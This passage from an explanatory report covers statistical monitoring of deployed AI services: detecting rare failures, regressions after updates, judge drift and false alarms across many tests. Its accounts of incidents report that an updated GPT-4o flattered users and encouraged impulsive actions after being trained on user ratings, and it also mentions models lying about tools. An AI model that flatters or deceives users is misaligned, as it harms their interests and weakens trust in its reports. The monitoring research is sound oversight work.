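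E-valuator needs past runs with known outcomes, which it splits into two halves. It uses one half to train a simple classifier for each step, which estimates how much more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one. This ratio would be an e-process if the estimates were exact. Because they aren't, E-valuator uses the other half to set its threshold, rather than relying on Ville's threshold of $1/\alpha$. It finds the highest ratio that each successful run in that half reached, and sets the threshold so that, with high probability, at most a share $\alpha$ of future successful runs will exceed it.

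Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of math and question-answering problems. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they allowed it to flag up to 40% of successful runs.

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
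| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score, threshold set on past runs | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator caught more than twice as many failures as the only other method that stayed under the limit. Stopping flagged runs early can also save computation. On a set of competition math problems, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

### Does the more complicated method help?

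Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared E-valuator with a much simpler monitor that raises a flag the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold. They used labeled examples to set that threshold in two ways. One method limits false flags on average, and a stricter one limits them with high probability. All the monitors received the same scores.

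In tests on math solutions from the small model Mistral-7B, the version of E-valuator with Ville's threshold of $1/\alpha$ exceeded the allowed share of false flags when that share was set at 5% or 10%. Estimation error is the likely reason, since Ville's inequality holds only for a true e-process. The version with a threshold set on past runs stayed within the allowed share.

On the math problems, the stricter simple monitor caught about as many wrong solutions as the second version of E-valuator, and caught them earlier, about halfway through the solution. On harmful content, the second version of E-valuator caught the most in conversations where people had tried to provoke the model, and the simple monitors caught the most in a set of single exchanges. The speed comparison is a little unfair to E-valuator because each monitor's average delay covers only the failures it caught, as with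 Itkin's hallucination detectors.

These results seem to conflict with the HotpotQA table, where a simple threshold did much worse than E-valuator. The quality of the scores may explain the difference. Sadhuka and colleagues used fairly weak verifiers, and combining several scores helps more when each score is weak. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, the scores mattered more than the choice of monitor. With about 30% false flags allowed, monitors caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions when they used a dedicated verifier, and about half when they used the model's confidence in its own words.

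Schirmer and colleagues also say that E-valuator, unlike their method, can't limit the share of missed failures. Sadhuka and colleagues note, however, that swapping the two hypotheses would let E-valuator do this.

Both methods assume that the labeled examples come from the same distribution as the traffic they monitor, so the guarantees can fail after a change in users or in the model. E-valuator also needs failed runs to train its classifiers. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred labeled runs were enough, but failures were common in their data. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a failure, a random sample of a few hundred will almost certainly contain none.

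The false-positive rates in these experiments are also far too high for rare failures. On the imaginary service, a detector with 94% sensitivity needed a false-positive rate of 1 in 106,000 for half its flags to be right. To guarantee that rate with 95% confidence, E-valuator would need at least 318,000 conversations that people had labeled harmless. The simple monitor would still need about 106,000 for its weaker guarantee, which holds only on average.

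## How can a change after a model update be detected and traced to its cause?

A control chart has to detect a rise in failures that could begin on any day. When a company releases a new model, it knows the date and can compare failure rates before and after. But a provider may switch models or adjust its software without telling its customers, and a bug can change an assistant's behavior without the company knowing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's responses in 2025. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks. Catching such unannounced changes requires continuous monitoring, and tracing the cause starts with working out when the change happened.

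### How many conversations does a comparison need?

Suppose an update to the imaginary service raises the rate of one failure from 1 to 1.5 per million conversations. The service wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power), using a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a way of testing AI agents for regressions, gives the standard formula for the sample size. In its two-sided form, which also looks for falls, the number of labeled conversations needed from each model is

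$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

where $p_0$ is the old rate and $p_1$ the new one. The answer is about 78 million. At that size, the old model's group contains about 78 failures and the new model's about 118. The difference is 2.8 times its own standard deviation, which is just enough.

If a judge could read every conversation without making mistakes, the service would collect 78 million conversations in under a day of full traffic. But companies often test an update on a small share of traffic first, and a 1% trial gives the new model only a million conversations a day.

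| New rate per million (old rate 1) | Labeled conversations per group | Length of a 1% trial |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.1 | 1.6 billion | 4.5 years |
| 1.5 | 78 million | 78 days |
| 2 | 24 million | 24 days |
| 3 | 8 million | 8 days |

The old model handles the other 99% of traffic, so its group can be much larger. But even if the service knew the old rate exactly, it would need about 40 days to detect the rise to 1.5. A tripling is about the smallest rise that a week-long trial can reliably detect. At a true rate of 1.5, the trial would still have an 18% chance of showing no more than the seven failures expected at the old rate.

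Detector errors raise these numbers quickly. With a detector that catches 80% of failures and falsely flags one in a million harmless conversations, detecting the rise to 1.5 requires 196 million conversations per group. With the earlier detector, with its 1% false-positive rate, it requires about 711 billion, or 19 years of the service's entire traffic for each model.

Changes in common failures are far easier to detect than changes in rare ones. Detecting the tripling of lies about tools that Williams and colleagues found between two GPT-5 models takes about 11,000 turns per model, while detecting the drop they found in disallowed self-harm content takes about 4 million.

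For failures that are more common still, the groups can be so large that even trivial changes are statistically significant. With 100 million conversations in each group, a failure that affects one conversation in 1,000 produces a significant result when its rate changes by little more than 1%. *AgentAssay* therefore also requires the observed difference to reach a minimum size that matters in practice. That minimum should be smaller than the rise the test is meant to catch, because if the two are equal, the observed difference will fall below the minimum about half the time when a real rise of that size occurs.

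### Control groups and changes in who is using the service

The simplest method compares the week before a release with the week after. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on testing new software, calls this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in the metrics. For example, people use a service differently at weekends. Google's engineers prefer to send a small part of the traffic (the "canary") to the new version and keep the rest on the old version as a control, so that both groups are exposed to the same weekends and news.

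The monitor has to count failures separately for each version. In Google's example, a new version that fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of traffic produces an overall error rate of only 1%, which could easily be mistaken for a routine problem. On the imaginary service, a 1% trial of the worse model would raise the total from 100 failures a day to 100.5.

A control group is only useful if its users resemble those in the trial. Suppose coding conversations on the imaginary service fail 3 times per million and all others 0.5 times. If 20% of conversations are about coding, the overall rate is 1 per million. If the new model attracts more programmers and coding grows to 40% of its conversations, its overall rate is 1.5 per million, even though its rate for each kind of conversation is the same as the old model's. The same thing happens in a trial open to volunteers if programmers are more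 likely to volunteer.

Choosing the trial users at random prevents this. After a full release there is no control group, unless the service keeps some users on the old model for a while. The service can still compare the old and new models separately on coding and on other conversations, then reweight the new figures to the old mix. This corrects only for differences that the service has recorded.

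It also makes sense to assign whole users, rather than single conversations, to a version. Google points out that a canary's response can change what the user asks next, and that request may go to the control and alter its behavior too. Google also strongly advises testing one canary at a time, because overlapping trials can contaminate each other's results.

Copying traffic tests the new version without exposing users to it. The old version answers the user, while the new one receives a copy of the request and its response is thrown away. For a chat assistant, this works best for a single reply. The user's next message responds to what the old model wrote, so a failure that builds up over a long conversation with the new model might never appear.

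### Resetting the baseline

After a release, a service usually has to measure a new baseline, since a control chart set for the old model may give constant alarms or none. But each model then only has to be about as good as the one before it, so small increases in failures can add up. If 12 monthly releases each raise a failure's rate by 10%, the rate more than triples in a year. Detecting one of these increases for a one-in-a-million failure takes 1.6 billion labeled conversations per model, or more than two weeks of all traffic, so most of the increases would go undetected. Comparing the first model directly with the last would take only about two hours of traffic from each.

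Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep", which can happen when the test for each new drug is only that it is not much worse than an existing one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated the same process for repeatedly updated medical software. Bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies that had no guaranteed limit on errors. Two policies designed to limit bio-creep controlled it without blocking many useful updates.

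A service can guard against this by comparing each release with both the previous one and a fixed reference, such as the model it was running a year ago. The fixed reference becomes less relevant as people start using the service for other things. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases and a fresh set. For very rare failures, the permanent set would have to include past failures, because a random set would contain almost none.

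### Three overlapping changes at Anthropic

In March 2026, users began complaining that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published the following month, traced the complaints to three separate changes. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API that other companies use to access Claude directly.

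| Change | In effect | Models | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who kept the default |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Sessions with the new system prompt |

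The first change lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Anthropic made it because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and the company eventually reversed the change.

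The second was meant to save money when a user returned to an old session. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so it can see why it made each edit. The new code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive.

This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and Anthropic staff using the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

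The third change was a system prompt instruction limiting Claude to 25 words of text between tool calls and 100 words in final responses, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

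Anthropic began investigating in early March, but the reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different parts of the traffic on different schedules, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. For six days in April, none of them was active.

Averaging over all traffic hides a problem like the idle-session bug. If a bug on the imaginary service doubles the rate of a one-in-a-million failure in 2% of conversations, the overall rate rises by only 2%. Detecting that rise would take about 400 days of full traffic from before the bug and another 400 from after it. Detecting the doubling within the affected 2% would take 12 days of traffic from before and 12 from after, but someone would first have to think of looking at sessions that resumed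 after an hour.

A test that measures the right thing can also miss a 3% drop. If a model's score falls from 80% to 77%, detecting the drop takes about 2,900 tasks per version, according to the sample-size formula. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, but a suite of a few hundred could still miss the drop. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its evaluations, so it isn't clear whether the original ones were too small or tested the wrong tasks.

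The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the Claude Code system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. It credits users with helping it find the problems by using the feedback command and posting specific examples online. These problems were fairly widespread losses of quality, which should be much easier to notice than a failure that affects one conversation in a million.

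### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a problem that more data might not have solved. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

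Before the release, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favorable results. It went with the results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

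The trial measured signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also trained the update with a reward based on those ratings. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of their interests could therefore do well in the trial because of that very behavior. A trial with a hundred times as many users would have measured the same misleading preference more precisely.

OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block releases over behavior problems even when trial results look good.

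### From a change to its cause

OpenAI's early explanation for the sycophancy was that several training changes had combined to cause it, though each had looked beneficial on its own. The new reward had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing components one at a time, as Anthropic did with its prompt, can miss this kind of interaction. If two changes do harm only together, removing either one appears to fix the problem, and adding either one to the old model appears safe.

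Dividing the traffic into groups can narrow the search for the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the company launched GPT-5.1. The increase didn't seem alarming until the word became much more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a response in that group therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as one outside it.

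This led the researchers to the reward used to train the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and used the words even more. Once a model has learned a behavior more generally, turning off the feature where the problem is concentrated may not be enough.

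Someone had to notice the goblins before anyone could count them. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to search for differences that nobody has thought to count. A language model reads two versions' responses to some of the prompts and proposes a difference in plain words. A blind test then checks whether this description distinguishes the versions on prompts that the first step didn't use. Testing on the same prompts would wrongly confirm many differences that arose by chance in the first sample. The method is still poorly suited to rare failures.

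### Watching a model from outside

A company that builds its product on another company's model can't see the provider's release schedule. It can send the same requests every day and check whether the answers change, but answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, and testing enough of them is expensive.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method, which sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some providers also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the method compares their averages over two periods. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with \$146 and \$332 for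 two alternatives.

The researchers used it to check 189 endpoints (each a particular model from a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes involved models with public weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

The study had no record of the true changes, so it used a strict threshold. To raise an alarm, a reading had to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. Over the roughly 375,000 endpoint-hours studied, a limit of three standard deviations would have produced about 500 false alarms if the readings were normally distributed.

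When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI wouldn't share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned token probabilities. The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's output. It looks for prompts on which the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. Even at the lowest temperature, the setting that makes a model's choices least random, such a prompt sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time.

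To find these prompts, the researchers send many short inputs three times each and keep any that produce different answers. They then monitor five of them, sampling each three times per check. If a prompt splits evenly between two answers, its three samples all match by chance a quarter of the time, but this would happen for all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks.

The method was about as accurate as the best existing method that uses only output, at a thirtieth of the cost. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, the provider Together AI had started redirecting requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model.

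Neither method shows whether a change makes a model worse. One of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 study was probably a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text, since the probabilities stayed the same. A new graphics chip can also set off the detector. Conversely, a fault that appears only in long sessions, like Anthropic's bug, might not change the reply to "x".

### Detecting harm without labels

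*RADE* proposes measuring the share of test requests for which an update changes the type of outcome, for example from answering to declining. Some of these changes will be improvements, but they show reviewers which requests to inspect. The measure misses cases where the model still answers but the answer is worse.

A service normally needs labels to find out whether performance has fallen. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method meant to work without them. D3M monitors a classifier whose inputs may have changed since training, and is meant to raise an alarm only if the change makes the classifier less accurate.

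D3M relies on disagreement between models. Many slightly different versions of a classifier can fit the same training data almost equally well. They tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones where the classifier is likely to be wrong. The method has three steps:

1. During training, the classifier's last layer learns a range of plausible settings instead of one.
2. On normal data, D3M repeatedly takes a batch, draws several versions of the classifier from that range, and records the largest share of inputs on which any of them disagrees with the main classifier.
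3. After release, it does the same with each new batch and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 95% of the normal batches.

The researchers tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. Patient data changed over the years after training, but the model's accuracy hardly fell. D3M raised few alarms, while methods that only measure changes in the data raised many. Accuracy did fall when the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included people over 85, and D3M detected this about as well as the best alternatives.

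The method's results were less consistent with little data. On a heart disease dataset, it detected the decline in 69% of tests with 50 patients, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. The method also assumes that accuracy falls because the inputs have changed. If the correct answers change while the inputs look the same, as when a company rewrites its content policy, the versions may still agree.

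Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that D3M can't yet monitor a language model that classifies text by following a prompt. An AI service might still use it on a trained safety classifier to detect when new kinds of conversation have made the classifier's flags less reliable. D3M would provide little information about rare failures in such small batches.

### Did the product change, or the judge?

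An AI product's quality scores can fall because the product has become worse or because the judge has become stricter. Judges are often commercial models, which their providers can update without notice. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their graders fixed, but a company that uses a commercial judge may not be able to do the same.

In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li distinguishes changes in the judge from changes in the product by using "anchors", a fixed set of 200 old responses that people have already scored. After every five new responses, the current judge scores one anchor again. A product update can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on them changes, the judge must have changed.

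Two e-processes run at the same time. The product monitor tests for a fall in the product's scores, using prediction-powered inference to combine a cheap judge's scores with a sample of scores from an expensive judge. The anchor monitor tests for a change in the expensive judge's scores on the anchors. If only the product monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is that the product changed. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the product monitor does, or within a set number of responses afterward (the "guard window"), the verdict is that the judge changed.

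Li tested this on ratings of AI assistants' answers, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 responses for each condition. In one test, the judge silently changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. The anchors detected the change in all 60 runs, typically about 500 responses after it happened. On a second dataset, of text summaries, they detected it in 50 of 60 runs. No run attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy test of attribution because the product monitor detects only falling scores, and the new judge raised them.

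In the harder test, the judge had a stricter prompt, which lowered most of its scores. With a guard window of 300 responses, the system attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and to the product in the other 10. With a window of 50, it attributed the change to the product in 29 runs. The product had also become worse in half of the 120 runs. Under Li's rule, "judge" is still the correct verdict in those runs, on the grounds that the product's scores can't be trusted until the judge has been rechecked. A team that stopped investigating after that verdict would miss the product's decline.

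Using too few anchors can lead the system to identify the wrong cause. When Li used only 50 and checked one after every 20 responses, the system responded to a large artificial change in the judge by attributing the problem to the product, which had not changed, in 48 of 60 runs. The product monitor had raised its alarm long before the anchors could reveal the change in the judge.

On unchanged streams, the anchor monitor gave a false alarm 3% of the time, compared with 75% for the uncorrected rolling z-test. In 16 of 60 runs, the rolling test's first alarm came before the change, which made its detection look faster than it was. Li also tried a Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, with a threshold set on unchanged data. It kept false alarms to 8% but detected the switch to the more generous judge in only 8% of runs.

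These experiments concern average quality scores, which a judge update can shift on almost every response. For rare failures, a much smaller change in the judge can matter as much. If an update makes the imaginary service's judge wrongly flag one more harmless conversation in every million, it adds about 100 false flags a day, as many as there are real cases of a one-in-a-million failure. A set of 200 ordinary anchors would have about a 1-in-5,000 chance of including a conversation that the update makes the judge get wrong. The service would do better to have people check a sample of the flags raised after the update. About half of them would be false if the old judge had raised almost no false flags.

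## How are false alarms limited across thousands of failure categories and user groups?

False alarms add up when a service runs many monitors. Suppose the imaginary service tracks 200 categories of failure in each of 50 user groups, such as countries or products, and so runs 10,000 tests a day. If each test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the service gets ten false alarms on an average day, even though each monitor has an average run length of 1,000 days. If the tests are independent, only about one day in 22,000 passes without a false alarm.

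As with flags, the share of alarms that are false depends on how common real changes are. If 20 of the 10,000 rates have really risen and the monitors catch them all, 10 of the day's 30 alarms are false. If only one has risen, 10 of the 11 alarms are false.

### Pooling and splitting

Merging the 50 groups would cut the number of tests to 200 but hide problems that affect only one group. A one-in-a-million failure happens about 100 times a day on the imaginary service, or twice a day in each group if the groups are equal in size. If a faulty setting raises one group's average from 2 to 10 a day, the average total rises only to 108. A control chart of the total with a limit of 130 would then have about a 2% chance of signaling on any day. At the normal rate, that group would have ten or more failures in a day only about once in 59 years.

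Splitting the traffic can hide a problem too. If failures rise by half in every group, the total goes from 100 to 150 and the pooled chart raises an alarm the same day. Each group's average goes only from 2 to 3, which is hard to see in one day's count. The service can test both the groups and the total, since the pooled tests add only 200 to the 10,000.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

One way to limit false alarms is to cap the chance of raising even one, which statisticians call the familywise error rate. Bonferroni's rule divides the allowed chance by the number of tests. To keep the chance at or below 10% a day across 10,000 tests, the service raises an alarm only when a test's p-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme if nothing has changed) is at most 0.00001. The rule works however the tests are related, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more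 than the sum of the tests' separate chances.

This strictness makes real changes harder to detect. In a group that averages two failures a day, an alarm at the 0.1% level requires nine failures in a day, while Bonferroni's rule requires 11. If the group's rate rises to ten a day, the chance of catching the increase on a given day is 67% with the nine-failure threshold and 42% with Bonferroni's.

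The other common target is the false discovery rate, the expected share of raised alarms that are false. (A day without alarms counts as zero.) Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure for controlling it in 1995:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit equal to its rank times the target rate, divided by the number of tests.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit.
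4. Raise an alarm for that test and for every test with a smaller p-value.

With 10,000 tests and a 10% target, the limit is 0.00001 times the rank, so the twentieth smallest p-value must be at most 0.0002. If nothing had changed, 10,000 tests at that level would produce two false alarms on average, and two is 10% of 20. These are the five smallest p-values from an invented day:

| Rank | P-value | Limit | Within limit? |
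|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.000013 | 0.00002 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.000034 | 0.00003 | No |
| 4 | 0.000038 | 0.00004 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.000110 | 0.00005 | No |

If no higher rank is within its limit, the procedure raises four alarms. It includes the third, even though the third exceeds its own limit, because the fourth is within its limit. Bonferroni's rule would raise only the first.

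### Why a daily stream needs a running budget

If the service ran this procedure separately on each day's 10,000 tests, most of its alarms over a year could be false, even with a false discovery rate of at most 10% every day. Suppose real changes cause one alarm on each of ten days. On the other 355 days, every alarm is false, and the procedure has up to a 10% chance of raising at least one. The service could then expect up to about 36 days with false alarms, compared with ten days with real ones.

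Running the procedure on all the year's p-values would control the overall share of false alarms. But Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, point out that repeating it as tests accumulate can keep changing past decisions. Engineers may already have acted on those decisions. Online methods instead make each decision using only the current test and earlier results.

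The simplest online method divides a fixed budget among all future tests. Its thresholds must shrink toward zero because their sum can't exceed the budget. In alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed in 2008, each test uses some of the budget, and each discovery (an alarm, true or false) adds some back. This works because a longer list of alarms can contain more false ones without exceeding the target share.

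LORD, a later method, divides its budget among tests on a fixed schedule and starts a new schedule after each discovery. With a 10% target, its improved version, LORD++, might start with a budget of 5%. The first discovery adds 5%, and each later one adds 10%. In this example, half of each amount goes to the next test, a sixth to the one after, then a twelfth, and so on.

| Test | Threshold with no discoveries | Threshold with a discovery at test 3 |
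|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| 3 | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 2.75% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 1.00% |

SAFFRON draws on its error budget only for tests whose p-values are above a cutoff, usually 0.5. When nothing has changed, about half of p-values fall above 0.5, so SAFFRON can use the number above it to estimate how many tests involve no real change. In exchange, it starts with half as much budget and gets back half as much from each discovery, so it does better when real changes are common. In simulations by Robertson and colleagues, it detected more real effects than LORD++ only when more than about 5% of the tests had one. If 20 of the imaginary service's 10,000 rates have changed, only 0.2% of its tests involve a real change, which is well below that level.

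Robertson and colleagues also applied the methods to 172,328 tests of how disabling particular genes affects mice. With a 5% target, a fixed budget produced 795 discoveries, compared with 8,517 for LORD++, 12,907 for Benjamini–Hochberg and 14,268 for SAFFRON. The differences show how much power a fixed budget loses when real effects are plentiful, although the counts don't show how many discoveries were correct.

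A reliable AI service would have the opposite problem, which the researchers call "alpha-death". During a long period without discoveries, an online method uses up nearly all its budget. On the schedule in the table, the threshold falls to one in two billion by the 10,000th test, which is the end of the imaginary service's first day. Slower schedules help, but their thresholds must also fall over time. A bad week is risky too, because a run of real alarms can add so much to the budget that later tests raise alarms on weak evidence. One remedy is to give old discoveries less weight over time. Another, for a service that gets its results in daily batches, is to use online versions of Benjamini–Hochberg, which control the false discovery rate both within each batch and over the whole sequence.

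### e-BH and dependent tests

The tests on an AI service are unlikely to be independent, because the same conversation can count toward several categories and a single update can affect every group. Ramdas and colleagues note that Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee requires independent tests or a particular kind of positive dependence. LORD++ and SAFFRON require independence for their full guarantee, and SAFFRON exceeded its target in some simulations with correlated tests.

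Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, proposed a version called e-BH that works under any dependence. It replaces each p-value with an e-value, such as the bettor's wealth in an e-process. e-BH sorts the tests from most wealth to least and finds the largest number $k$ for which the top $k$ bettors each have at least

$$\frac{\text{number of tests}}{k\times\text{target rate}}$$

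For 10,000 tests and a 10% target, one alarm by itself requires \$100,000. Twenty alarms require \$5,000 each.

If e-BH raises $k$ alarms, each false one makes up $1/k$ of the list. The bettor behind it has at least \$100,000$/k$, so its share of the list is at most its wealth divided by \$100,000. The total share of false alarms is therefore at most the combined wealth of the bettors on unchanged rates, divided by \$100,000. Those bettors have at most \$1 each on average, or \$10,000 together, so the share of false alarms is at most 10% on average. This bound holds even if the bettors tend to win at the same time, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

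This protection makes the method less sensitive. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the actual false discovery rate is often far below the target, so e-BH misses changes it could have reported. In the betting example, where the failure rate doubled, a bettor needed about 12 million conversations to reach \$100 and would need about 30 million to reach \$100,000.

### Detecting changes in many streams

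A monitor that runs indefinitely, such as an e-detector, will eventually raise a false alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) show in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that this conflicts with controlling the false discovery rate. If nothing ever changes, the first alarm must be false, so stopping to report at that moment gives a false discovery rate of 100%, however long the average run length is.

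One proposal is to limit the error relative to how long the monitor is expected to run, a measure called "error over patience". The method runs a Shiryaev–Roberts or CUSUM chart on each stream and applies the e-BH rule to the charts' values. If the imaginary service wants a false discovery rate of at most 10% whenever it chooses to report within a year, a single alarm needs a chart value of 36.5 million. If twenty streams alarm at once, each needs about 1.8 million.

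A single chart with an average run length of 1,000 days needs a threshold of only 1,000. But detection delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so raising the threshold from 1,000 to 36.5 million makes the delay about 2.5 times as long. For a rise from 10 to 15 failures a day, the approximate formula gives a delay of 16 days instead of six.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams for 400 steps. In some runs nothing changed, and in others the averages of 10 or 50 streams rose by half a standard deviation. The delays are the average number of steps until the method had identified 80% of the changed streams.

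| Method | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changed | Delay, 10 streams changed | Delay, 50 streams changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate charts, no correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Same charts with Bonferroni's rule | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Same charts with e-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |

e-BH gets faster when more streams change, because each additional alarm lowers the threshold for the rest. Detecting that something has changed somewhere is usually faster still, since a method can pool weak evidence from many streams without working out which ones are responsible.

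The false discovery rate also depends on when results are reported. An earlier method from Axel Gandy and F. Din-Houn Lau keeps this rate at 5% at any time chosen in advance. But when Dandapanthula and Ramdas stopped the method at its first alarm, the rate was 62%, even though half the streams had changed at step 101.

All these methods need enough data from each stream. If the imaginary service's judge reads 1% of traffic, each of the 50 groups contributes 20,000 conversations a day to the sample, and a one-in-a-million failure appears in a group's sample about once every 50 days. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) discusses monitors that can't observe every stream at once and choose which ones to sample next. A service could direct its judge the same way, toward groups that have started to look suspicious.

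### Searching a tree of categories

Choosing how finely to divide failures is another pooling problem. "Wrong drug dose" might belong to "bad medical advice", which belongs to "harmful advice". A rise in failures could be confined to the narrowest category or spread thinly across the whole branch. The tree-based scan statistic, or TreeScan, searches all levels of such a hierarchy at once. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, trace it to Martin Kulldorff's 2003 work on deaths from occupational disease. They found 44 studies of the method, including 16 that used it to monitor vaccines.

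TreeScan gives each category a score based on a likelihood ratio, which compares the number of cases with the number expected. It then simulates many datasets with no real effect and records the highest score in the tree for each one. A score from the real data is significant at the 1% level if no more than about 1% of these simulated maximums are at least as high. One threshold covers the whole search, and it accounts for the overlap between nested categories because the simulated data have the same overlap.

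Yih, Daley and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-based data mining for safety assessment of first COVID-19 booster doses*, used a version that also searches over time. They followed people for 56 days after a booster and looked for diagnoses that clustered in any period of 2 to 28 days, compared with the rest of the 56 days in the same people. The search covered tens of thousands of diagnoses and hundreds of time periods, with a significance threshold of 0.01.

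After 1.87 million Moderna boosters, 283 of the 519 cases of hives occurred on days 11 to 15. If the cases had been spread evenly over time, about 46 would have occurred on those days. The adjusted p-value was 0.0001, and doctors had already reported this delayed reaction.

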